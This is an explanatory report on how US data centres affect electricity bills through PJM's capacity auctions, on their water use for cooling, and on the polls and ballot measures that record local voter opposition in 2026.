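E&E News' headline is therefore misleading in attributing the whole of a 76% rise in the first quarter to data centres. Ostrovsky attributes up to a quarter of that rise to them. However, the monitor's estimate covers only the capacity market. It leaves out anything data centres added to energy or transmission prices (Utility Dive, 2026), so the true effect is probably larger.

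An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day. If suppliers passed on the $11.11 evenly, it would add about $10 a month to the bill. The actual amount varies a good deal. Suppliers pay for capacity according to their customers' use at peak hours, so households that use a lot of air conditioning pay more. Utilities that own power plants or have bought ahead are less exposed to the auction price, which is why PJM says the $16.4 billion is not the total cost to customers.

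Bills show the same variation. *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant*, from the newsletter theenergynewsbeat, reports that New Jersey bills rose by between $22.67 and $28.02 a month in June 2025, which the state's utility board attributed mainly to capacity prices. Maryland's consumer advocate expected customers of the utility Pepco to pay $2.50 a month more in 2026/27, while customers of Baltimore Gas and Electric would pay $3.36 less after credits. Neither state's figures separate the effect of data centres from other causes.

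In Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, regulators approved an increase in household bills of $11.24 a month for 2026 but did not say how much of it was due to data centres. The state's legislative auditor projected in 2024 that unconstrained data centre growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical bill by 2040.

Data centres also need transmission lines, and people in other states may pay for them. *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, by the newsletter writer Phillips, reports that Maryland's consumer advocate has complained that PJM's rules assign the state $2 billion of capital costs for lines that data centres made necessary. The advocate expects these lines to add about $1.6 billion to Maryland bills over ten years, although hardly any of the data centres are in Maryland.

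### Are households paying for data centres that don't exist?

Most of the demand behind the monitor's figures comes from data centres that are not yet running. PJM's forecast for the 2028/29 auction included 21,470 MW of data centre load, of which 16,436 MW was not already in its historical data. Utility Dive reports that forecast load above existing data centre load accounted for $21.3 billion over the first three of the four auctions. That is more than 90% of what the monitor attributes to data centres in those auctions.

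Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) gives a similar split for the auction of December 2025. Speculative forecasts raised capacity prices by 61%, while existing and committed data centres raised them by 4%. (The association's headline figure of $47 billion is the total cost of three auctions, not the part due to data centres.)

Critics of PJM conclude that its forecasts and auction rules raised bills more than actual electricity use did. A column in RTO Insider, a trade publication, blames poor forecasting and "phantom" projects, which is plausible because developers file many duplicate requests. PJM has partly conceded this. According to the American Public Power Association, PJM's January 2026 forecast lowered its near-term peaks partly because utilities had vetted large-user requests more carefully. Even so, the data centre load in the next auction rose from 17,071 MW to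 21,470 MW.

PJM is usually compared with Texas, which has also attracted enormous numbers of data centre proposals but has no capacity auction. Generators in Texas earn most of their money by selling electricity, at prices that can jump when supply is tight, so a proposed data centre has much less effect on prices before it opens. Ostrovsky reports that Texas prices rose substantially less than PJM's, in line with the national average. Gas plants are also easier to get approved in Texas, so the lack of a capacity auction doesn't explain the whole difference. Texas customers may also pay later, through price spikes, if data centres open before enough new plants do.

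The critics are right that customers have received little in return. A high capacity price is supposed to attract new power plants, yet the July 2026 auction brought in only 525 MW of new generation and upgrades, against a shortfall of 6,831 MW. PJM usually holds the auction at least three years before the delivery year, but it held this one only about 23 months before, which is too little time even to get a large gas turbine delivered. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility board, also concludes that non-market constraints are holding back new supply. For now, most of the extra money goes to the owners of existing plants.

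The fairest reading is that expected demand from data centres created the shortfall, and PJM's rules made every customer pay for it in advance. Without the 16,436 MW of forecast data-centre growth, PJM would have had a surplus. Some of these projects will open, so PJM would be reckless to plan for none of them.

The argument continues over the next auction, for 2029/30, which runs from 9 to 15 December 2026. Phillips reports in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs* that the monitor warned the auction could add another $5 billion to $10 billion in data centre costs. Consumer advocates from five states asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, to postpone the auction until PJM takes data centres out of the forecast. PJM's board refused to delay, arguing that buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable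 and that the cap already protects customers.

### How a large-load tariff works

State regulators have a more direct tool called the *large-load tariff*, which is a special rate and contract for very large users. It is meant to keep other customers from paying for lines built for a data centre that never opens or that uses half the power its owner requested. The large user agrees to pay for most of the capacity it reserves, even if that capacity goes unused. A financially weak user may also have to put up collateral, such as cash or a bank guarantee, which the utility can keep if the user fails to pay. Any user that ends the contract early owes an exit fee.

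Ohio's utility commission approved such a tariff for AEP Ohio in July 2025. New data centres above 25 MW must pay for at least 85% of the power they say they will need, for up to 12 years, including a ramp-up period of up to four years. They must also show that they can afford this, and they owe an exit fee if they cancel.

Under the tariff, a developer who reserves 500 MW pays for at least 425 MW once the site has ramped up. At an illustrative grid charge of $8 per kilowatt per month, the minimum bill is $3.4 million a month. If the site draws only 200 MW, a bill for actual use would be $1.6 million. The developer still pays the other $1.8 million, which AEP Ohio might otherwise have to recover from other customers. Over eight years at full size, the minimum payments add up to about $326 million. An exit fee equal to three years of minimum payments would be about $122 million.

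These sums are minor for a company that will actually build a 500 MW AI data centre, which costs around $15 billion, but they are a serious risk for a speculator with no land or customer. After the tariff took effect, data centre requests to AEP Ohio fell from more than 30 GW to about 13 GW. A tariff like this can therefore improve the forecasts as well as protect other customers, and it probably helps serious projects by shortening the queue.

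AEP Ohio's tariff does not solve the problem in the capacity market, because AEP Ohio runs the lines while its customers buy their electricity from other suppliers. A data centre can pay everything it owes under the tariff and still push up the price that PJM charges everyone. Virginia went a little further in November 2025. From 2027, large new customers of Dominion Energy must commit for 14 years to pay for at least 85% of the grid capacity they reserve and 60% of the generation. This protects households from paying for plants that Dominion builds for a customer that disappears, but it does not change PJM's auction price.

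The monitor proposes taking data centres out of the general auction and making them buy capacity in a separate one. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Industrial Info Resources that the present system imposes the cost on all customers. He has argued for a separate auction for some time, so his firm's estimates also support a policy it favours. PJM declined to comment on the estimates.

PJM is instead planning a one-time purchase of about 6.8 GW of new supply, with contracts of up to 15 years. Theenergynewsbeat estimates that this would cost at most $1.38 billion a year. Under the original plan, all customers in an area would have shared the cost. FERC accepted the plan in September 2026 but suspended it for five months, largely because households might end up paying for data centre growth. The US Energy Department had also told FERC that large users should pay for the generation they need.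 In October PJM filed an amended version that divides the cost among areas according to the growth of large users in each. Areas with more of that growth would pay more, but utilities and state regulators would still decide how to split the charge between data centres and other customers there.

### What company pledges cover

*How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) describes a compact with the White House in which technology companies, including Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntarily promised to pay all the costs of the new power plants and transmission that their data centres need. They also agreed to sign long-term energy contracts, so that households don't pay if a project uses less power than planned. Microsoft and Anthropic have made similar promises of their own, and Microsoft has said it will stop accepting local tax breaks.

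The compact is nonbinding, so neither a household whose bill goes up nor a state regulator can enforce it. Its terms become enforceable when a company signs a contract with a utility that includes them, or when regulators write them into a tariff that applies to everyone. A tariff also applies to developers who never signed the compact, including the speculative ones whose requests inflate the forecasts.

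The wording also leaves a gap, because a company can pay for every new plant and line it needs and still raise the price that PJM pays to existing plants. Most of the $29.4 billion consists of these higher payments. A company avoids the problem if it adds as much capacity as it uses by the time its data centre opens, but not if the plant it pays for opens three years later.

### Would paying end the resistance?

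AI companies can easily afford to pay. At $555 per megawatt per day, the maximum average price in PJM's planned purchase, capacity for a 1 GW data centre would cost about $200 million a year. That is around 2% of what a company would earn from renting out the chips. A rule that charged data centres the full cost would therefore be unlikely to reduce AI compute by much, and might even increase it if the rule led regulators to approve more connections.

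Lower electricity bills would address only part of the opposition to data centres. Axios' *Local opposition creates roadblocks for AI boom* lists noise, water use and fear of losing jobs to AI alongside energy bills. Tran adds air pollution, the loss of rural land and secrecy. In Hermantown, Minnesota, officials discussed a Microsoft data centre for more than a year before residents found out.

Payment would probably help most with governors and state utility commissions, who answer to millions of people who pay for electricity but will never live near a data centre. It would help less at a county zoning hearing, where the people attending would live close enough to hear the fans.

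## Does water supply limit data centres?

Residents who oppose a data centre often object to its water use, and their city or county often owns the utility that would supply the water. If the utility refuses, the developer usually has to change the cooling system. That rarely ends the project, because a data centre can do without cooling water if it has enough electricity.

### How cooling uses water

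The loop that carries heat away from AI chips is sealed, so it uses almost no water once filled. Data centres use most of their water to release that heat outdoors. Cooling towers evaporate water all year, while dry coolers, which blow air over coils, evaporate none. Many new sites use dry coolers with *evaporative assistance*, which run dry for most of the year and evaporate water only in hot weather.

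When a company calls a site "closed-loop", it may mean only the loop around the chips. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that Meta has secured up to 8 million gallons of water a day for a closed-loop campus it is building in Lebanon, Indiana.

*Withdrawal* is all the water a user takes, and *consumption* is the part that does not come back, mostly because it evaporates. Data centres consume about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with an average of 12% for public water supply. Homes send most of their water down the drain, and a town downstream can use it again. Withdrawal is therefore the better measure of strain on pipes and treatment plants, while consumption better measures strain on a river or aquifer.

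Data centres also use water indirectly, at the power plants that supply them. EnergyTech's *Water, More than Power, May Prove Critical Challenge* puts this indirect consumption at about 54 billion gallons a year in the United States. That is two to three times the 19 to 23 billion gallons that Han and colleagues estimate data centres consumed directly in 2024. Indirect consumption could reach 94 billion gallons by 2030, partly because demand for power may keep coal plants open longer. Most of this water is not drinking water, so it doesn't use up capacity at city treatment plants.

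Data centres' direct water use is tiny compared with the country's other uses. The withdrawal figures in the table come from Han and colleagues. Those for irrigation and power plants are calculated from each use's share of the total.

| Use in the contiguous United States | Withdrawal, million gallons a day |
|---|---|
| Crop irrigation (2010–2020 average) | about 105,000 |
| Power plants (2010–2020 average) | about 104,000 |
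| Public water supply (2010–2020 average) | 35,400 |
| Data centres, direct use, 2024 | 68–79 |
| Data centres, direct use, 2030, if water use per kilowatt-hour stays the same | 223–402 |

Even the highest estimate of data centres' water use in 2030 is about 0.4% of irrigation withdrawals and 1.1% of public supply. Their share of the water that public systems *consume* would be larger, at 4 to 7%, because so much of the water they use evaporates.

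### The hottest day of the year

National totals are a poor guide to local shortages, because moving water over long distances is rarely practical. Annual totals are also misleading, because a utility has to size its treatment plants, pumps and pipes for the day of highest demand. Data centres need most of their water on the hottest days, when other customers also use more.

Engineers measure this with the *peaking factor*, the highest daily water use divided by average daily use. It is usually 1.5 to 2.5 for a utility's other customers taken together. At one Iowa data centre with evaporative assistance, water use in the busiest month was 4.3 times the average. Han and colleagues multiply this by 1.5, a standard adjustment from the busiest month to the busiest day, and get a peaking factor of at least 6.45. A planned AI data centre in Wisconsin, where the weather is rarely hot enough for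 cooling to require water, has a factor above 30.

A cooling system that saves a great deal of water over the year can therefore save much less on the peak day. These figures, also based on Han and colleagues, are for a data centre with 100 MW of computing equipment in a moderate climate:

| Cooling system | Average withdrawal, million gallons a day | Peak capacity to reserve, million gallons a day |
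|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Dry coolers with evaporative assistance | 0.13 | 1.0 |

Average water use falls by a factor of eight, but peak use falls by a factor of only 2.5. Liquid-cooled AI servers can run warmer, which may lower the peak to about 0.5 million.

Meta's Lebanon campus shows how far peak-day water demand can exceed the annual average. At 1 GW, it would use 24 million kilowatt-hours a day. Meta's existing American sites withdraw 0.20 litres per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the campus would average 4.8 million litres, or 1.27 million gallons, a day. Evaporative assistance typically runs for only 5 to 15% of the year. If the campus used all its water in the hottest 15%, it would need about 8.5 million gallons on each of those days (1.27 ÷ 0.15), close to the 8 million in its contract. The contract also lists an average of 4 million gallons a day, but Han and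 colleagues think this is a placeholder in case the cooling design changes.

The national estimate multiplies forecasts of the electricity that data centre computers will use by the water use per kilowatt-hour that twelve large operators reported for 2024. It then converts consumption into withdrawal and applies a peaking factor of 4.5. That factor comes mainly from northern Virginia, where data centres' combined peak is 3.5 to 3.7 times their average, plus a 25% safety margin. The water capacity that American data centres need would rise from 306–357 million gallons a day in 2024 to 1,003–1,809 million in 2030, an increase of 697 to 1,451 million. For comparison, New York City supplies about 1,000 million gallons on an average day. If operators cut their water use per kilowatt-hour by 10% a year, the increase would be 227 to 604 million.

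This estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. The forecasts put growth in data centres' computing load at 21 to 32% a year, which is probably too slow if AI's power demand keeps roughly doubling. On the other hand, the higher range assumes that new sites will use water at the same rate as the 2024 fleet, when many of them use much less. Some of the capacity may also exist already.

The limited spare capacity of local water systems is a bigger obstacle than money. At $10 million to $40 million per million gallons of daily capacity, the higher range would cost $7 billion to $58 billion over six years, while companies worldwide are spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI. But only 708 of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States serve more than 100,000 people. In the last national survey, from 2006, systems serving 100,000 to 500,000 people had an average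 of 3.9 million gallons a day to spare, and a single large campus can need more than that. When a developer asked Newton County, Georgia, for about 6 million gallons a day, a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water".

### Trading water for electricity

A dry cooler can cool only to a little above the temperature of the outdoor air. Evaporation can cool further, down to a limit called the *wet-bulb temperature*, which can be 15°C or more below the air temperature on a hot, dry afternoon. A site without water has to make up the difference with faster fans and refrigeration, which use electricity.

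Liquid-cooled AI servers need less evaporative cooling than air-cooled servers. Their cooling loop can run at around 40°C, compared with about 29°C for air-cooled servers, so a dry cooler can handle them alone except in very hot weather. However, air still removes about 20% or more of the heat in liquid-cooled AI racks.

Over a whole year, dry cooling uses moderately more electricity than evaporative cooling. Han and colleagues compare two Nevada data centres of the same company, and the one that relied mainly on dry cooling used 6.4 to 10.2% more electricity for the same computing. The gap is larger on the hottest days. Companies report savings of 10 to 35% from evaporative cooling, and Amazon claims 25 to 35% for its new Louisiana campuses.

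The top of that range is very unlikely to apply to the total power of an efficient AI site. In Epoch AI's breakdown, everything except the computers uses about 29% of the site's power at peak load, so even eliminating cooling could not save 35%. The higher figures may refer to the power used by cooling equipment alone, or to less efficient buildings.

If evaporative cooling cuts a site's peak power use by 10%, a site with a fixed 1 GW connection has to give up about a tenth of its computers to switch to cooling that doesn't evaporate water. Chips become 40% more efficient each year, so the loss equals about four months of efficiency gains. Alternatively, the owner could keep all the computers and slow some of them down on the hottest afternoons.

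The extra electricity for dry cooling matters more to the grid than to the owner's budget, because it is needed in the few summer peak hours when the grid has the least to spare. A water utility that limits its own peak demand can therefore raise the electric utility's. Han and colleagues want the two utilities to plan together, and they treat cooling water as a kind of battery for the grid. Amazon has pledged up to $400 million for public water systems in Louisiana, partly for this reason.

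### Lebanon, Indiana

Lebanon had a water shortage before Meta arrived. The Bond Buyer's *Bonds in the works to bring water to Indiana industrial development* reports the mayor as saying that the city could pump at most about 4.6 million gallons a day, and that a planned Eli Lilly drug plant would take 0.8 million of that. After Lilly reserved its share, the city stopped approving new housing and other development, according to the Daily Journal's *Citizens Energy, Lebanon to tap drinking water fund*. Indiana's economic development agency had been considering a 35-mile pipeline from aquifers near Lafayette, which started a long dispute over regional water rights.

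The city chose to buy water from Indianapolis's utility instead. Citizens Energy Group (2026) expects construction to take about six years. The work includes expanding two treatment plants and laying about 52 miles of water mains, which require about 475 easements from property owners. It will cost just over $560 million. The utility is borrowing the money from a state fund and says its existing customers will not repay it. Lebanon also has to treat the returning wastewater. Lebanon Utilities' *Lebanon WWTP Expansion & Clean Water Improvements* puts the wastewater plant's required peak capacity at 48.3 million gallons a day, up from 15 million.

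Lebanon Utilities expects the water to arrive in stages, with up to 2 million gallons a day in 2027, 10 million in 2028 and 25 million in 2031. A Citizens executive told Mirror Indy that these are maximum flows, not averages. Han and colleagues conclude that Meta's campus may be unable to run at full capacity until 2031, when its full 8 million gallons a day becomes available.

But Meta can open before then. It began construction in February 2026, ENR reports, and its first phase was to receive only 500,000 gallons a day, according to IBJ's *Meta’s planned $800M investment in Lebanon could lead to $4.8B, mayor says*. Han and colleagues list five other allocations in the industrial district, which add up to about 2.9 million gallons a day. In 2028 the new supply could cover those and leave about 7 million gallons a day for Meta, if the city gave it the rest. Any shortfall would also affect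 only the hottest days, so the six-year wait probably delays only a small part of the campus's computing.

The cost is not a serious deterrent either. Han and colleagues estimate that Meta's share of the new water and wastewater capacity is worth about $270 million, less than 3% of the campus's $10 billion price, as given in the Clinton County Daily News headline *Meta Breaks Ground on New $10B Data Center Campus at LEAP*.

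### Tucson's Project Blue

Elected officials in Tucson, Arizona, refused to supply water to a 290-acre data centre campus that the developer Beale Infrastructure planned just outside the city. Beale wanted the city to annex the land, which was the only way to get city water. According to City of Tucson's *Project Blue*, the campus and a second site would have used about 1,910 acre-feet (622 million gallons) a year. Apart from drinking water in the first two years, nearly all of this would have been treated wastewater, and it came to only 6% of the city's treated wastewater supply. Beale also offered to pay for more than $100 million of pipes and other infrastructure, and to replace every gallon it used.

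The city council unanimously rejected the plan in August 2025. Within six weeks Beale had a new design that used no water for industrial cooling (AZ Luminaria, 2025). Paul Cunningham, a council member, told KGUN 9 that after the refusal "all of a sudden they had air-cooling technology". The county had already approved the rezoning and the land sale, so Beale went ahead without the city. State regulators approved its power contract four to one in December 2025, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County*.

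The council's refusal did set the project back, and may have delayed it by a year or more. Amazon, the intended operator, pulled out, and one of three unnamed sources told the Arizona Daily Star that the company "can't live with air cooling". Beale began talks with Meta, and in December 2025 still expected to open in 2027. A year later, Kunichoff (2026) reported in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* that the target for the first phase was the end of 2028. Losing Amazon and redesigning the cooling are both plausible causes of the delay.

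Beale said the new design would not increase its electricity request. Either the original request included some spare power, or the cooling system will leave less power for the computers on hot days.

The campus will now draw on two wells of its own. Arizona Daily Star's *Beale drilling two wells at Project Blue data center site* reports the company's estimate that it will use 17 to 22 acre-feet a year, about 1% of the original plan for two sites, plus 1 to 3 million gallons to fill the cooling loop. The council's vote therefore saved a great deal of water, but most of the water saved was treated wastewater, and the campus will still use desert groundwater.

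In 2024, before any developer had applied, the nearby town of Marana passed an ordinance barring its utility from supplying drinking water for data centre cooling. Beale responded with an air-cooled design, and the council unanimously rezoned about 600 acres for it, according to KGUN 9's *Data center moves forward*. The two sites there would need 550 to 750 MW each.

### Is water overtaking power as the main limit?

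Han and colleagues write that within five years, water will matter more than power in choosing sites for data centres. They attribute this projection to *Forecasting Large Loads in the Age of AI and Data Center* (2025), the consultancy E3's white paper on forecasting electricity demand. Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026) repeat the claim in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, but they cite Han and colleagues for it and the two papers share an author, so the papers are not independent evidence.

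The trade press has made the same claim, drawing on Bluefield Research, which studies water markets. But an analyst at the firm says that "the water story has moved upstream", because developers are designing new AI campuses with closed-loop cooling and recycled water. The firm is mainly concerned with the water that power plants use.

Water supply probably does not limit data centres in general. A developer without water can switch to dry cooling and pay for more electricity, but there is no substitute for electricity. The data centres served by Loudoun Water in northern Virginia had about 4 GW of computing equipment in 2024. Han and colleagues calculate that cooling all of it by evaporation would take 20 to 50 million gallons of water a day at the peak, while the utility had less than 30 million to spare. The actual peak was 10.9 million, because most of the sites use dry cooling. Limited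 water may have influenced how those data centres were cooled, but it did not prevent their construction.

Natural scarcity has not stopped construction either. Akinade and colleagues report that a 250 MW data centre would take 43% of the river water available in a drought at Phoenix, and effectively none at The Dalles, Oregon. By their measure, Phoenix's data centres already use more water than its rivers can sustain, yet companies are still building rapidly in Arizona. The Dalles has an enormous river, but to keep up with Google's demand it wants to enlarge a reservoir on federal land, which requires federal approval.

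The claim that water limits data centres is more convincing for sites that rely on evaporative cooling and get their water from a small utility. Akinade and colleagues calculated that, across ten American sites, evaporation from a single data centre would use between 0.2% and 134% of the local utility's peak-day capacity. In Botetourt County, Virginia, Google can start with 2 million gallons a day, but expanding to 8 million will require a new water source. The county says that finding a source and bringing it into service can take 20 years or more, far longer than a typical wait for a grid connection.

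It also holds where the grid is full, because a developer there can't buy the extra electricity for dry cooling. The water and electric utilities there each need to know how much the site will use on the hottest day, but most operators publish only annual totals. ITIF, a Washington think tank, opposes federal mandates in *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), but wants states to require standardised disclosure from each site and a joint water and energy review for large sites. Han and colleagues would add each site's peak-day use to those disclosures.

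## How strongly do voters object, and how have they voted?

The officials who grant or refuse land, water and power answer to voters, and most Americans with an opinion now say they would oppose a data centre near their home. The share opposed varies a lot with the question asked. Two polls from the same week of August 2026 found 46% and 75% opposed.

### What the polls find

Gallup first asked about data centres in a survey on 2–18 March 2026. It asked whether people favoured or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence", with four possible answers from strongly favour to strongly oppose. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, only 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded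 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

The clearest record of change comes from Heatmap, an energy and climate news outlet, which has asked registered voters four times whether they would support a data center near their home. In August 2025, 43% were in support and 42% were opposed. Opposition rose to 51% in February 2026 and about 70% in May. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that opposition reached 75% in August.

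Other pollsters offered different answer choices. Pew Research Center asked people how comfortable they would be with a new data centre in their area (*Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center let people say that they neither supported nor opposed one (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). In a poll by the research firm Public First, presented in ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), about as many people took neither side as in the Annenberg survey. Volcovici and Lange cover a June poll in *Americans wary of AI-driven data center boom, Reuters/Ipsos poll shows*, and Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* gives that poll's local figures.

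| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Against a local data centre | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2–18 March | Adults | 71% | 27% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March | Adults | 49% | 21% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Six days to 8 June | 4,531 people | 57% | 14% comfortable |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adult citizens | 61% | 14% |
| Pew Research Center | 20 July–9 August | 10,548 adults | 60% not comfortable | 26% at least somewhat comfortable |
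| Public First for ITIF | 8–12 August | 2,007 adults | 46% | 26% |
| Heatmap | 8–13 August | 2,045 registered voters | 75% | – |

The gap between the two March polls comes almost entirely from Annenberg's middle option. In Annenberg's poll, 30% of respondents took neither side, while only 2% of Gallup's respondents had no opinion. Among those who took a side, 72% were against in Gallup's poll and 70% in Annenberg's.

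It doesn't fully explain the low figure in August, because even among people who took a side, 64% were against in Public First's poll, compared with 81% in Annenberg's a few weeks earlier. Public First asked about data centres alongside nine other kinds of development, which may have made them seem more ordinary, and its respondents may also hold milder views. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports similarly low numbers from the poll that Public First ran for Politico in July. Data centres were still the least popular of the ten in the August poll, with net support of −20 points, compared with +21 for warehouses.

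Pew found that opinion of data centres worsened over a shorter period, between January and August 2026. The share of Americans who consider them mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54%, and the share who consider them mostly bad for nearby residents' quality of life rose from 30% to 49%. Part of the rise reflects growing awareness, since the share who had never heard of data centres fell from 25% to 12%. But both shares also rose among people who had heard of them, from 52% to 61% for the environment and from 40% to 56% for quality of life.

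### How the wording changes the answer

People object less to data centres somewhere in America than to one in their own community, and even less if the data centre serves something they use. When Public First asked about building more data centres in the country as a whole, 42% were in favour and 24% against if they were for online banking, video streaming and photo storage. If they were for training AI models, 31% were in favour and 33% against.

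Appeals to the national interest don't seem to help the industry much. In a poll by the Rainey Center, a policy group, 48% put local concerns first even if that meant more data centres being built overseas, and 28% took the opposite view. Only 33% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll agreed that building data centres at a rapid pace was mainly a good thing, and 64% disagreed, more than the 57% who opposed a data centre in their own community. The "not in my backyard" attitude that Jones describes is probably not the whole explanation, because it should have produced less opposition on the national question than on the local one. Few opponents live near a data centre anyway. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally are fighting a losing battle* (Bove, 2026) puts the share at 8%.

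Promises about water use and electricity costs make more difference. In Third Way's *What's in It for Me*, 43% of respondents support and 41% oppose data centres built the "right way", meaning that they use no water and pass no electricity costs on to other customers. That question was about data centres in the respondent's state, so some of the improvement may come from their being farther away. According to E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*, a Politico poll in early 2026 found many Americans willing to accept a local data centre even if it raised their bills a little, but the poll came before most of that year's rise in opposition.

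*AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,247 registered voters in December 2025. Everyone read that a Microsoft data centre in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in a month. A random third also read that seven golf courses use as much water, and another third that 100,000 homes use as much electricity. More than 60% were opposed, and the comparisons had almost no effect. The figures that everyone read may have increased opposition, which would explain why it was higher than in Heatmap's poll two months later.

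In the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project*, researchers at the University of Virginia asked people who did not support a local data centre what payment would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, though 22% said it would take more than $1 million. Paying $10,000 to everyone in a town of 12,000 would cost $120 million, or 2% of the price of a $6 billion data centre. Answers to hypothetical questions are a poor guide to what people would accept, but these suggest that developers could afford to win over many opponents.

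### Who objects, and why

Democrats object more than Republicans, but most people in both parties object. Gallup found strong opposition among 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans. In Pew's August survey, 68% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said they would be uncomfortable with a local data centre, counting independents with the party they lean towards. Companies plan most new sites in rural areas, where residents were as uncomfortable as Americans overall.

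In April, Gallup asked people to give their reasons in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the use of resources, with water and energy at 18% each. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, including traffic, a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher bills, and 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. Most supporters mentioned jobs.

Electricity bills seem far more important to voters when pollsters ask about them. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% worried that data centres would raise their bills. TechSpot's *71% of Americans now oppose data centers near their homes* (2026) reports that 53% of voters in Heatmap's May poll blamed data centres for higher electricity costs. But Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* reports that in a November 2025 YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, expectations about quality of life mattered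 more to people's support for data centres than expectations about electricity prices.

Researchers disagree about how much of the opposition to data centres is about AI. Seb Wride of Public First attributes the growth in opposition to rising concern about AI in general. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) draws a related conclusion from a randomised experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. People weighed the pros and cons of the other facilities, but treated a proposed data centre as a question about the AI industry.

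Annenberg's surveys count against Wride's explanation for the growth in opposition. Local opposition rose by 12 percentage points between spring and summer, while the share expecting AI to harm the country stayed about the same (42%, then 39%). Heavy users of AI were also as likely as light users to oppose a local data centre. Distrust of AI may well explain why data centres are less popular than warehouses, but the sudden rise in 2026 needs another explanation, most likely the spread of local disputes and the news coverage they attracted.

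### The votes of 3 November 2026

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres on 3 November and favoured limits in 40 of them. These figures come from *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections.

| Measure | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida | Approved |
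| Partial ban, such as on large data centres only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine | Approved |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin | Approved |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Ohio | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Ohio | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois | Approved |
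| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio | Defeated |
| Rezoning of land for a data centre | 4 | Ohio | Defeated |
| Other steps towards allowing a project | 2 | Nevada, Ohio | Defeated |
| Extra review of large developments | 1 | North Dakota | Defeated |

Only 17 of the 41 measures were full or partial bans, and they were in five states, so the headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is wrong. Some partial bans would still exclude almost any large site. A ten-year partial ban in Kansas covers data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The approval requirements also cover large projects. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that needs more than 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

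Many of the partial bans apply only to data centres of 25 MW or more. National Law Review (2026) explains that thresholds of 20 to 25 MW roughly separate what the public considers a normal data centre from the huge campuses that hyperscalers build. With as much compute per megawatt as today's largest AI sites, a 25 MW site would hold about 21,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of what OpenAI's Abilene site holds. A 25 MW limit therefore allows a bank to house its servers but rules out nearly every site that matters for AI compute.

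Critics object that the thresholds are hard to measure, rest on old data about typical sizes, and may be lower than the point at which utilities treat a customer as a large load. The last objection is weak in Ohio, because AEP Ohio's special tariff also starts at 25 MW. Texas's rules for large users start at 75 MW.

The Conserve Ohio campaign wants to apply the 25 MW limit statewide through a constitutional amendment. Ballotpedia News' *Massachusetts initiative would require local voter approval and other conditions* (2026) reports that in June the campaign gave up on the 2026 ballot and is now aiming for 2027. That vote would matter far more than any local vote, because a developer rejected by one Ohio town can currently try another.

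### Votes before and after

Voters had also favoured limits in all six local measures they decided earlier in 2026. In April, residents of Port Washington, Wisconsin, where Oracle and OpenAI are building a $15 billion data centre, voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require a public vote on future special tax districts worth $10 million or more (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). Cities use these districts to finance large developments. The measure did not affect the existing project. In June, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, backed a full ban on data centres. Governing notes that the city council had already imposed one by ordinance, so the measure mainly ensured that only another public vote can lift the ban.

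The industry won in Clarksville, Arkansas, on 1 December. About 65% of some 1,006 voters upheld two ordinances that let the city issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a $6.6 billion data centre and cut its property tax by 65% for 30 years. The developer, Serverfarm, must repay the bonds. It had already started construction, opened an office in town and given $150,000 to the school district. Debra Hobbs, a former state legislator who helped force the vote, told the Arkansas Advocate that she thought this spending had won people over (*Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*, 2026). Including Clarksville, voters have favoured limits in 46 of the year's 49 measures.

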